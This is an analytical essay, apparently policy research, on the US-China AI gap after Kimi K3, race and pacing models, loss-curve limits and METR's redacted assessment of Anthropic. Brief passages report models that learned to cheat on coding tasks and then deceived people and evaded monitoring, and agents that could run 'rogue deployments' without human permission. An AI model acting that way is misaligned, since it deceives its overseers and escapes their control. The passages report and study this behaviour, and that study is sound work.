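The administration's responses mostly aimed to hold Chinese companies back. Bessent still supported open-source models but threatened companies that trained illicitly on American outputs, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP, a Mexican university's news digest. Stan (2026), *White House*, reports the accusation about chips and distillation, which Nvidia's chief executive disputed. Greer spoke of a "level playing field" in an interview quoted in Duncan, *As China advances in AI, Trump faces a new test*, and the White House did not tell Duncan what it planned to do. The race models let each side choose only its own speed and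 care, so they leave out sanctions on a rival, which need not make anyone's AI less safe.

Some of the pressure on President Trump had little to do with who was ahead. CNA's *Trump under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026) attributed it to companies choosing cheaper Chinese models over more powerful American ones. That pressure would remain even if everyone agreed that the gap was eight months. *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans on Chinese open source* (Feng, 2026) likewise linked the debate over bans to the spread of Chinese models abroad.

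Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with China, used an estimate to ask for more testing. In his letter, he cited unnamed experts who put China three to six months behind. He asked how Commerce would measure the danger while CAISI had no permanent director, and why the government had reportedly blocked CAISI from publishing assessments.

Xi's speech is hard to read as Beijing's response to Kimi K3. He gave it at China's main annual AI conference, and Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China’s burgeoning AI efforts* (2026) notes that the release coincided with it. Moonshot may have timed the release to suit the conference.

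American AI companies had the most direct opportunity to race by cutting precautions, but no public evidence shows that any of them did so because of Kimi K3. Anthropic and OpenAI released Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra in early September, but scaling01 presumed within days of Kimi K3's announcement that both had already finished training their next models. Kimi K3 could have led the companies to change the release dates or shorten the final tests, but it can't be why they built the models.

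### Why the cause is hard to establish

Arena's rankings came out on the same day as the model, so nobody can tell from the timing whether people reacted to the rankings or to the model itself. Many of the measures also predated Kimi K3. In January, the House had voted 369 to 22 to close a loophole that lets Chinese companies rent restricted chips in foreign data centres. By mid-May, the White House had issued a memo on distillation, and a House committee had unanimously approved a bill against it. Congress questioned officials about chip sales to China on July 14, two days before the release, according to FDD's *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers Pose a Serious* (2026).

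A better comparison would use cases where a model was released without an estimate, or an estimate was published without a new model. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025 without an official estimate, roughly fits the first case. A former State Department official writes in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict Chinese AI* that the US government tested R1 within a week but did not publish the results for months. American share prices fell anyway. Stanford HAI's April 2026 report that the gap had "effectively closed" came without a new model. It produced headlines but no known change of policy.

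These two cases suggest that releasing a new model has more effect than publishing a new estimate of the gap, because people can use the model and see its price. The comparison is rough, since public leaderboards also ranked R1 and its release gave journalists far more to write about than a statistic would.

The joint cybersecurity test is another comparison, because it gave officials new information about a model that was already public. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick posted that it showed Kimi K3 was still behind the leading American models. Three weeks later, Khanna cited its finding that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. Both read the report correctly, one as reassurance and the other as a warning. The debate over bans was still going on five days after the report was published.

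Sacks's remarks support the claim that reports of near-parity intensify racing, but no documented action by a company or government does yet. This kind of comparison could miss a slow effect. Arbel and Tokson argue that talk of a race can start one, because each country treats the other's extra investment as a threat and invests more in return. If repeated estimates strengthen the belief that countries are racing, the harm would build up over years and would not be visible in any single week. Better evidence would be a company document or an official's testimony that linked a shorter safety test to a particular estimate.

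### The same lead, opposite policies

Chan said the American lead was several months or more. A month later, on May 14, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) described it as at least several months, but Chan and Anthropic disagreed about what to do.

Chan thinks export controls are only a partial solution because they slow Chinese AI now but also push China to build its own chip industry. Chinese chips made up 41% of the country's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia had held 90% or more before 2023. Chan wants the government to keep using controls selectively and put most of its effort into American AI.

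Anthropic wants tighter controls, and argues in its paper that it may be possible to "lock in a 12-24 month lead" if the United States stops chip smuggling, closes off foreign data centres and prevents distillation. It cites a forecast that Huawei's chips will supply only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026, and 2% in 2027. This is consistent with Chan's 41%, because China could make a large share of the chips it uses and still have far fewer than the United States.

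The 12-to-24-month figure is a forecast that depends on policy, so it needs different evidence from a measured lag. Kimi K3 does not settle whether the forecast is right. Anthropic could say that the gap narrowed because the loopholes stayed open, while a critic could say that the controls had failed. Anthropic has some support from Moonshot's shortage of computing power, which led Moonshot to stop accepting new subscribers three days after the announcement because it could not serve them all. But the paper also said that Chinese laboratories seemed to be moving away from open source, and about two months later Moonshot released the weights of its best model, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms.

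Anthropic argues that a long lead is safer because, in a close race, companies would feel pressure to skip careful testing and governments would hesitate to regulate. Armstrong gives a similar warning about near-parity, but Anthropic concludes that the leader should widen the gap instead of hiding it. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since it sells closed models that compete with cheaper Chinese ones. But its proposal to let the government block unsafe models would apply to Anthropic too.

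Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputes seven of the paper's assumptions in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. His main objection concerns how quickly a better model becomes national power. Anthropic says a government could field a new military capability within weeks. Ding replies that electricity took decades to transform armed forces and that more than ten other general-purpose technologies also spread slowly. He adds that Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, so a good Chinese model would not guarantee wide use.

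Whether an eight-month gap matters depends on which side of this disagreement is right. Eight months is a long time if a new model changes the military balance within weeks. If the change takes ten years, the gap hardly matters, and the long-term harm of pushing China to make its own chips matters more. Measuring the gap more accurately would not settle the disagreement. AI might also spread faster than electricity did, especially if it speeds up its own development, and one reader complained that Jeffrey Ding had given that possibility too little attention. Ding has an intellectual stake in the answer, since his book argues that such technologies spread slowly.

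His reply to the safety argument is weaker. He doubts that a large American lead makes AI safer, but the passage he quotes from Armstrong and colleagues is about adding teams to a race. Their model supports Anthropic on the size of the gap, because a leader with a wide, known lead can be more cautious. Stafford and colleagues would have been a better source for him, since they find that a capable and hostile laggard may gamble while it is behind. He also warns that tighter chip controls would make cooperation with China on safety harder, whereas Anthropic thinks China will negotiate more productively when the United States is well ahead.

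Dan Wang put America's lead over China in AI at six to nine months in *America and China*, a November essay for the Hoover Institution's Freedom Frequency. According to its subtitle, Americans must "settle their AI fears and energize their hopes" to pull ahead. Wang used to think China was better placed in the long run but changed his mind because the gap in computing power is still widening and China's economy is weak. The essay applies his theory that America is a "lawyerly society" and China an "engineering state", and a contest between the two suits that theory. Anthropic could cite Wang's estimate to argue for tighter controls, and a safety campaigner could cite it to argue that America has time to slow down.

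Arbel and Tokson, both law professors, reject the AI race itself and want the government to weigh the costs and benefits of AI regulation as it does for drugs or cars. They accept that a lead has some value, but think any lead will be temporary because knowledge about AI leaks. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, it kept quiet about how the model worked, but the release showed that the approach could succeed, and DeepSeek had R1 ready four months later. Faster American development may therefore speed up China's as well.

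This argument works better against Wang's call to pull ahead than against Anthropic's plan. Arbel and Tokson admit that countries have kept leads for decades in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips, where success depends on manufacturing skill and huge investment. Anthropic wants controls on those machines and the chips they make. Anthropic also agrees with Arbel and Tokson that calling the competition a "race" wrongly suggests a finish line.

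### Whether a short-lived estimate is worse than none

CAISI's eight-month figure described V4 Pro, and the release of Kimi K3 did not make it false. But people used the figure as a summary of the American lead, and for that purpose it was out of date after 11 weeks. An estimate that goes out of date so quickly can do harm if someone relies on it for a decision that is hard to reverse, such as setting a long schedule for security repairs.

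A lag measures how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. How long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level is a separate forecast, and part of the problem is that readers confuse the two. Counting eight months forward from May 1 gives January 2027, about when Amodei and Musk expected China to approach the frontier. They may not have reasoned this way, but officials easily could. In July, scaling01 put Kimi K3 about five months behind, but projected that Chinese models would not match Claude Mythos Preview until March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic released it to selected partners.

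Officials would probably have been worse off with no estimate, because they would have relied more on opinions like SemiAnalysis's, which was more reassuring than CAISI's figure and proved less accurate in July.

A range would have helped if CAISI had chosen it to show how much the gap could change. Officials already had a range of six to 12 months, but it didn't help because it reflected different publishers' estimates of the current gap. CAISI could have written that V4 Pro was about eight months behind, that past Chinese lags had ranged from four to 14 months by Epoch AI's measure, and that a single strong release could shorten the gap by several months. Kimi K3's lag of 4.4 months would then have been less surprising, since it was near the bottom of the published range. A government asking whether its lead exceeded six months would not have got a clear answer from such a range, but in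 May no clear answer was available for more than a few weeks ahead.

An expiry date also has to be chosen carefully. If CAISI had set its eight-month figure to expire after three months, it would have lapsed on August 1, two weeks too late to affect the coverage of Kimi K3. It would have been better to have the figure expire at the next major Chinese release. GLM-5.2 came out in mid-June, so the figure would have been out of date before Axios could compare it with Kimi K3, although journalists could still have quoted it.

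Neither change would have altered the July reaction much, because Sacks relied on Arena's ranking and investors seem to have cared about price and competition. Still, the word "erased" would have been harder to defend, and officials would have had less reason to be surprised. Faster testing might have done more. Just Security contrasts the unpublished R1 results with the Kimi K3 assessment, which took only days. But that assessment came out a week after the release, when the first rankings had already shaped the debate. To publish on release day, the institutes would have needed access to Kimi K3 before Moonshot announced it.

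## Publishing progress so that competitors can slow down together

In January 2026, an interviewer at the World Economic Forum asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause in AI development if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he replied. Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange and examines what would make such restraint possible. One of its conclusions is that companies need to see quickly what their rivals are doing. This is the best theoretical reply to the warnings against publishing.

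### When both companies prefer to slow down

In Armstrong's model, each team chooses once how careful to be and can't respond if a rival takes advantage. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the same two economists, drops that restriction. Its two companies can each choose any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed) and change it at any moment. A company's capability is its total progress so far. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g*, between 0 and 1. There is no risk while the more capable company stays at or below the level that safety knowledge can handle. Above that level, a disaster can strike at any time and would permanently end both companies' profits.

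At full speed, a company's own progress raises its profit at a rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers that profit at a smaller rate *β*. If both race, both profits grow at *α* − *β*. If both companies are level with safety knowledge and move at speed *g*, they run no risk, but their profits grow only at *g*(*α* − *β*). Either racing or moving at speed *g* can be an equilibrium, depending on the risk.

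Racing adds (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) to the growth of profits and exposes them to disaster. Tied companies therefore both prefer pacing, which means deliberately slowing down so that safety work can keep up, when

effective hazard ≥ (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*)

The hazard is the rate at which disasters occur. It may rise as capability gets further ahead of safety, so the paper uses an "effective" hazard, the constant rate that would give racing the same value.

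If *g* is 0.5 and *α* − *β* is 0.04, the threshold is 0.5 × 0.04, or 2% per unit of time. The table also uses invented values (*α* = 0.10, *β* = 0.06 and a discount rate of 0.06) and shows each company's total expected profit as a multiple of its current profit per unit of time.

| Hazard per unit of time | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Possible equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 33 | 25 | Racing |
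| 3% | 20 | 25 | Racing or pacing |
| 6% | 12.5 | 25 | Pacing |

At 3%, both companies would be better off pacing, but they can still end up racing. A company that slows down alone loses ground to a rival that keeps going, and the risk returns once the rival catches up and moves ahead. In one of the paper's examples, a leader facing a rival that always races gets 0.3396 by slowing down until the rival catches up and 0.3448 by racing immediately. The difference is only 1.5%, but it is enough to keep them racing. When the danger is above a second threshold of (1 − *g*)*α*, or 5% here, a leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does.

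These thresholds are high for a fast-growing industry. The paper doesn't specify the unit of time, but growth of 4% per month is plausible for AI companies. A hazard of 2% per month means a 21% chance of disaster within a year, and executives who thought the danger was lower than that would prefer to race. However, the companies in the model care only about their own lost profits. If they also cared about harm to others, they would accept pacing at a lower risk.

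Faster safety research also helps. Raising *g* to 0.75 cuts the first threshold to 1%, because companies then give up less growth to keep pace with safety. But pacing can fail if capability is already far beyond what safety research can handle. Existing models would stay dangerous during a pause, so the companies would face high risk for a long time and may prefer to carry on.

### Why hidden progress makes restraint harder

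Companies can sustain a slower pace when each expects its rival to respond to cheating. In the simplest arrangement, both keep to speed *g*, and if either goes faster, both race from then on. Holding back is less risky for a company that can see its rival's speed, because it can speed up as soon as the rival does.

Hidden internal models weaken this protection. Suppose a company learns about its rival's progress only after a lag *L*, when the rival deploys its model. A company that secretly moves to full speed can then build a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival responds. The rival can then start racing too, but it can't take the lead away. With the same invented values as before, the longest lag at which pacing remains an equilibrium is as follows.

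| Hazard per unit of time | Longest lag that allows pacing |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0 |
| 2.5% | 4.3 |
| 3% | 9.1 |
| 4% | 23.1 |
| 5% or more | Any lag |

If the unit of time is a month and the hazard is 2.5%, companies can sustain pacing if they hide their models for four months, but not five. Showing rivals an internal model earlier could therefore rescue an agreement. It can't guarantee that an agreement will hold, because racing remains an equilibrium at every lag. The analysis also assumes that an internal model creates neither profit nor danger before deployment. A company that uses its internal models for research benefits immediately, so the table may understate real companies' temptation to cheat.

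*Racing to Ruin* assumes that stopping is permanent and ends the risk from further development. If each company can see immediately when the other stops, neither continues past the point where the added danger of another step would outweigh its added profit. At that point, each company knows that if it stops, its rival will see this and have no reason to continue.

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that news of a stop arrives after a random delay. If the average delay is long enough, there are equilibria in which neither company ever stops and disaster is certain. If the average delay is short, both companies always stop eventually, but each would like to stop second and waits for proof that the other has stopped. Under some further conditions, how far they overshoot is at most proportional to the average delay.

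Faster news can make things worse, though, if each company suspects that its rival might not stop under any circumstances. When trust is moderate, speeding up detection can at first destroy an equilibrium in which both stop early, because each company then loses little by waiting for confirmation. Stopping early works again only when detection becomes faster still. This is a concern for companies that publish occasional snapshots of their progress, since a small increase in transparency could do harm even if a large increase would help.

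### Amodei's call and Anthropic's measurements

In September 2026, Amodei called for companies to pace frontier AI development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. According to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Sam Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. More than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had also signed a statement asking the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. Critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of established companies. The economic model gives that worry some support, since its companies slow down only when doing so raises their own expected profits, and the public might prefer a different speed.

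That month Anthropic also released figures about its own work in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. They cover how much AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how Anthropic produced the first measurement. The company sampled about 15,000 research and development tasks from its July records, including Slack messages, and grouped them into categories. Claude studied how staff and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was. By these ratings, Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude did none of the measured work entirely by itself.

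These figures describe what is happening inside a company, which public rankings can't do. But the share of tasks Claude leads, 26%, doesn't measure the speed of research. If people still do the slowest tasks, research as a whole may not have sped up much. Anthropic also used Claude to judge Claude's work, so a systematic error in Claude's judgement could affect the figures for both months.

The oversight figures are also hard to interpret. In August, Anthropic's real-time monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion agent actions. The agents may have rarely tried anything dangerous, or the monitor may have missed most of what they tried. Anthropic cautioned that safety research often needs less computing power than training does, so safety's share of the total doesn't show how much effort it receives.

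A competitor can learn little from Anthropic's figures about whether it is ahead, but seeing that automation at Anthropic rose quickly in six months could worry it as much as a ranking would. Anthropic expects the figures to change if companies coordinate on pacing, and plans to let outside evaluators from several organizations monitor them from inside the company.

### OpenAI publishes its loss curve

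On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss, which is closer to a direct measure of progress. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that developers should use this measure to compare models and set shared safety standards. He acknowledged that publishing the record "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought the urgency of agreeing on shared safety measures outweighed that concern.

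Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge collection of text. Researchers measure the loss by giving the model text it hasn't seen, taking the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next, and averaging the results. A loss of 0.9 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 41%, and a loss of 0.7 means about 50%. Some researchers call the loss "log-perplexity" because it is the logarithm of another measure, perplexity.

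OpenAI measured 13 models on text from its own codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the results for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. Pachocki expects models to gain further "transformative capabilities" as the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. He proposed common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they had reached an agreed milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

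The sudden bend in the curve may partly reflect how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord raised this possibility and that OpenAI admits its set of unseen text is small. Mowshowitz doubts that the bend is an artefact. He also points out that the curve shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Judging OpenAI's progress by pretraining alone would have missed most of what it achieved in that time.

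A rival could respond to the curve by speeding up, as the contest models predict, especially since the curve included an unreleased model from that same month. Anthropic's visible response was to publish its own curve 12 days later.

### Kaplan's reply

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan described Anthropic's loss curve as a response "in kind". 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology report, says the curve runs from the first Claude model in 2023 to three internal models from August, September and November 2026. The November model had a much lower loss than its predecessors and scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, on a measure of general capability.

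In this exchange, as in the theory, one company acted and another responded. But a company gives up much less by publishing a curve than by slowing down, so the exchange is only weak evidence that each would slow down if the other did.

The curves can't show which company is ahead. Each company measured its loss on its own code, and Anthropic's models divide text into many more tokens per word, according to *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 90. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their average losses per token are 0.90 and 0.69. The lower average would put the second model inside Pachocki's danger window even though it is no better at prediction.

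According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on Kaplan's post, readers can compare only the slopes of the curves. But equal improvements can produce different slopes. If both models in the example improved by the same total of 9, the first model's figure would fall by 0.09 per token and the second's by 0.07. Comparing percentage changes would avoid this, as long as neither company changed how it divides text in the meantime.

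Most of these problems have a practical solution. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily build one dataset for testing every company's models. It could also measure loss per character instead of per token. The current curves show only each company's rate of progress, but these changes would let outsiders rank the companies' internal models, with all the risks that critics of publication describe.

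Kaplan mainly objects to using loss as a limit, most importantly because loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which developers reward the model for solving problems and behaving well. The table compares loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, based on figures that oaoage reproduces.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
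|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Three versions of Claude Sonnet also have nearly identical losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

Kaplan also objects that a company can shift its loss by changing how it trains the model or formats the test. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. They think auditors would catch such an obvious trick but might miss a subtler one.

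Kaplan also warns that a limit on loss would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. The Chinese commentary *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026) connects this warning to Anthropic research from November 2025, in which models that learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring in other situations. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic's post also points out that companies could use the time gained to find better ways to train models.

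Those better methods would bring back the problem of hidden progress. A company could stay under the limit for a year while collecting improvements it had not yet used. If it then broke the agreement, it could jump ahead before anyone responded, like the company with the secret lead in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Larsen and colleagues call this an overhang and note that other developers could also get the unused methods through theft or leaks. They still support a limit on loss, because it would delay dangerous capabilities and create a standard that companies could improve. But they would prefer a limit that also restricted the discovery of new training methods.

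Kaplan would instead combine several measures, including a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He wants Anthropic to share data on these measures with OpenAI and others. Another option is to limit the computing power companies use to improve capabilities. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to specify what such a limit would cover. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than let a company relabel capabilities research as something else.

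### What the gap would become after a slowdown

All these plans so far involve American companies, and the usual objection is that Chinese companies would overtake them. Estimates of how many months behind the Chinese companies are seem to answer that objection but, as tilmanr and Schaeffer argued, someone deciding whether to slow down needs to know how large the gap would be after the slowdown.

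A rough calculation with Epoch AI's figures shows how much this could matter. When Moonshot released Kimi K3, the best American model was 5.2 points ahead. The best American models had been gaining about 14 points a year and the best Chinese models about 12. Suppose American companies halve their speed for a year and gain 7 points.

| Chinese progress during the slowdown | Gap after one year | Lag after one year |
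|---|---|---|
| Continues at 12 points a year | 0.2 points | less than 1 month |
| Also halves, to 6 points a year | 6.2 points | about 11 months |

The United States loses nearly all of its lead in the slowdown if Chinese companies make their own progress, but keeps it if they depend on copying new American models. The outcome is probably somewhere between these, because Chinese companies do original research but also have more to learn from existing American models. The measured gap of 5.2 points is the same in both cases, so a government can't use it to predict which to expect.

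A better estimate would have to separate the sources of Chinese progress. Researchers could check, for example, whether Chinese models improve more slowly after American companies block access to their systems, or during long intervals between American releases. This evidence would be hard to interpret because Chinese companies also gain computing power and staff over the same periods. But even a wide range for the gap after a slowdown would be more useful than a precise estimate of today's gap.

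Publishing this kind of estimate could also provoke less of a reaction than publishing a rank. A follower would learn how much it depends on the leader, which its engineers probably know already, and the leader's government would learn how much of its lead it would lose by slowing down. If it would lose very little, the estimate is an argument for slowing down. If it would lose the whole lead, publication could strengthen the case for racing, though a government that slowed down without knowing this might soon reverse its decision anyway.

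Stafford and Trager found that some bargains between a leader and a laggard need a gap that is neither too small nor too large, so the largest possible lead isn't necessarily the goal. For example, a leader might offer to share its technology if the laggard gives up the race. A leader that is barely ahead has little to offer, and one that is very far ahead may see no need for a deal. To strike such a bargain, negotiators would need to know whether the gap was inside a certain range and would stay there while they talked.

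### Released models and internal ones

Public estimates cover released models, so they can't supply most of what pacing requires. On December 4, an index based on public tests would have rated Anthropic on Fable 5.2, although the company had a much stronger model from November and another internal model it had kept unreleased since August. In the invented example with a monthly hazard of 2.5%, four months of secrecy was almost the longest lag at which pacing could still work.

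The companies' own curves shortened that lag from months to weeks. But publishing them is voluntary, so a company planning to cheat could stop or leave out its best model. Each company can eventually see what its rival has really built, as the theory assumes, only if someone outside the rival examines its internal models and confirms the figures, as METR did when Anthropic gave it access to confidential data.

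## METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic and other forms of limited disclosure

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, used confidential data from Anthropic. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

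The assessment compares Anthropic with its own past, but competitors can still use it to judge their own standing. If a competitor starts the year level with Anthropic and continues at Anthropic's old pace while Anthropic doubles that pace, the competitor will end the year at a level Anthropic passed six months earlier.

### What METR saw and concluded

METR's evaluators spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, with a combined effort equal to roughly two and a half full-time employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

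METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. That could mean Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

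Overall, METR estimated that speed on well-specified tasks had doubled, but it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If both figures are right, Anthropic would have sped up by only about 20% without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

### What readers can check

Anthropic could redact any non-public information without METR's consent. METR kept the right to disclose that information had been redacted and to say whether its findings depended significantly on it. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The withheld evidence included estimates of algorithmic progress (improvement from better methods rather than more computing power), details of bottlenecks, and forecasts. METR found some redactions hard to describe without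 revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide.

Readers can therefore see roughly where evidence is missing and check part of the benchmark trend against released models, but this is of limited use. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. The argument fails only when the graph includes internal models, which outsiders can't test.

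Readers also can't check the 80% figure, or whether anything is likely to stop the acceleration. Mowshowitz took the assessment to mean that METR had seen no bottleneck to further acceleration, but he noted that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Releasing everything might not settle the matter, because METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, though that ambiguity is also a reason to let more people interpret it.

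Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information was confidential and "could accelerate other AI developers". A competitor could speed up because it copied a method, or because it learned that it was falling behind. The redactions make copying harder, but they did not hide the conclusion. AP (2026) reported the same day that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. A competitor inclined to try to catch up had all the information it needed to do so, though there is no public evidence that any did.

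### One estimate in two versions

METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

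Both versions can be accurate, but "not yet by a factor of 2" fits 1.2 as well as 1.97, and a reader planning for the next year would want to know the actual figure. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

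Access also helps reviewers catch smaller errors. In a May review of an earlier risk report, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey response as a negative answer.

### Who learns what

Publishing a conclusion without its evidence is one of several compromises between full publication and secrecy.

| Form of disclosure | Who learns what | Main harm it avoids |
|---|---|---|
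| Conclusion without evidence | Everyone learns the result, but only the evaluator sees the reasons | Rivals copy the developer's methods |
| Delay | Evaluators or officials learn now, everyone else later | Rivals respond while the information is fresh |
| Range | Everyone learns the rough size of the gap | A close rival works out exactly how small a cut in safety would put it ahead |
| Report to government only | Officials learn the result, and rivals and the public do not | Rivals react to the news |
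| Confidential exchange between companies | Each company learns the others' position, and the public does not | Hidden progress undermines an agreement to slow down |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defends showing evidence to evaluators instead of the public, on the grounds that some information relevant to safety is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Evaluators see this information and then share "evidence and reasoned conclusions". Three weeks after that announcement, the public got the conclusions and rather little of the best evidence.

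Anthropic could partly fix this by letting METR publish the redacted material in a year, when a training method that would help a competitor today may be common knowledge. That would be too late to inform decisions about 2026, but readers could check whether METR's judgement had been sound and adjust their trust in its next assessment.

A range works best when the evaluator chooses it to reflect what is uncertain, as METR did with 1.3 to 3. Anthropic's phrase "not yet by a factor of 2" gives only an upper limit and omits that the company's own estimate was close to that limit.

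Reports to government keep information from rival companies, but they give it to officials who could fund a catch-up effort or relax a safety rule. The public also has to depend on those officials. Mowshowitz endorses Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Legislators could then question the company about the full assessment, and competitors would not learn its training methods unless someone leaked them.

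Companies that exchange figures confidentially learn exactly how close they are, so the exchange does not protect against the danger of near-parity in Armstrong's model. It makes sense mainly for companies that already want to slow down and need to check on each other.

METR had taken almost the opposite approach in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It examined internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, gave each company a private report, and published one account covering all four. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so readers learned about a shared danger but not which company was ahead.

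### What a warning tells a rival

A company can reveal its progress even when it publishes only a safety warning. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. This alerted defenders to flaws they had to fix, but it also showed competitors that Anthropic had a model that could find them. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing".

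To isolate this effect, Ding assumes that a warning proves the danger but gives no direct information about the sender's progress. A laboratory with proof of a dangerous capability may be more or less advanced, and its rival can't tell which. The model uses the following quantities, here with simple invented values.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *q* | Share of laboratories with such proof that are advanced | 0.6 |
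| *u* | How likely the rival must think it is that the sender is advanced before speeding up pays | 0.5 |
| *b* | Benefit to a laboratory from warning defenders | 1 |
| *K*_H | Loss to an advanced laboratory if the rival speeds up | 2 |
| *K*_L | Loss to a less advanced laboratory if the rival speeds up | 1 |

A laboratory also loses something by preparing a warning, and some laboratories lose more than others. An advanced laboratory loses more when the rival speeds up because it has a more valuable lead to protect.

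If the rival never reacted to warnings, both kinds of laboratory would warn equally often, and 60% of warnings would come from advanced ones. That is above the 50% threshold at which speeding up benefits the rival, so it would want to react. If it always reacted, an advanced laboratory would lose 2 by warning and gain at most 1, while a less advanced one would lose 1 and gain at most 1, so neither would warn.

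The rival therefore reacts to some fraction *x* of warnings. An advanced laboratory issues a warning if preparing it costs less than 1 − 2*x*, and a less advanced one if it costs less than 1 − *x*. If preparation costs are spread evenly, the number of warnings from each group is proportional to its size multiplied by its limit. The rival is indifferent when half of all warnings come from each group:

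0.6(1 − 2*x*) = 0.4(1 − *x*)

The solution is *x* = 0.25, so the rival speeds up after a quarter of warnings. Advanced laboratories then warn only if their preparation cost is below 0.5, while less advanced ones warn at costs up to 0.75. At a cost of 0.6, a less advanced laboratory would publish its evidence, but an advanced one would withhold the same evidence.

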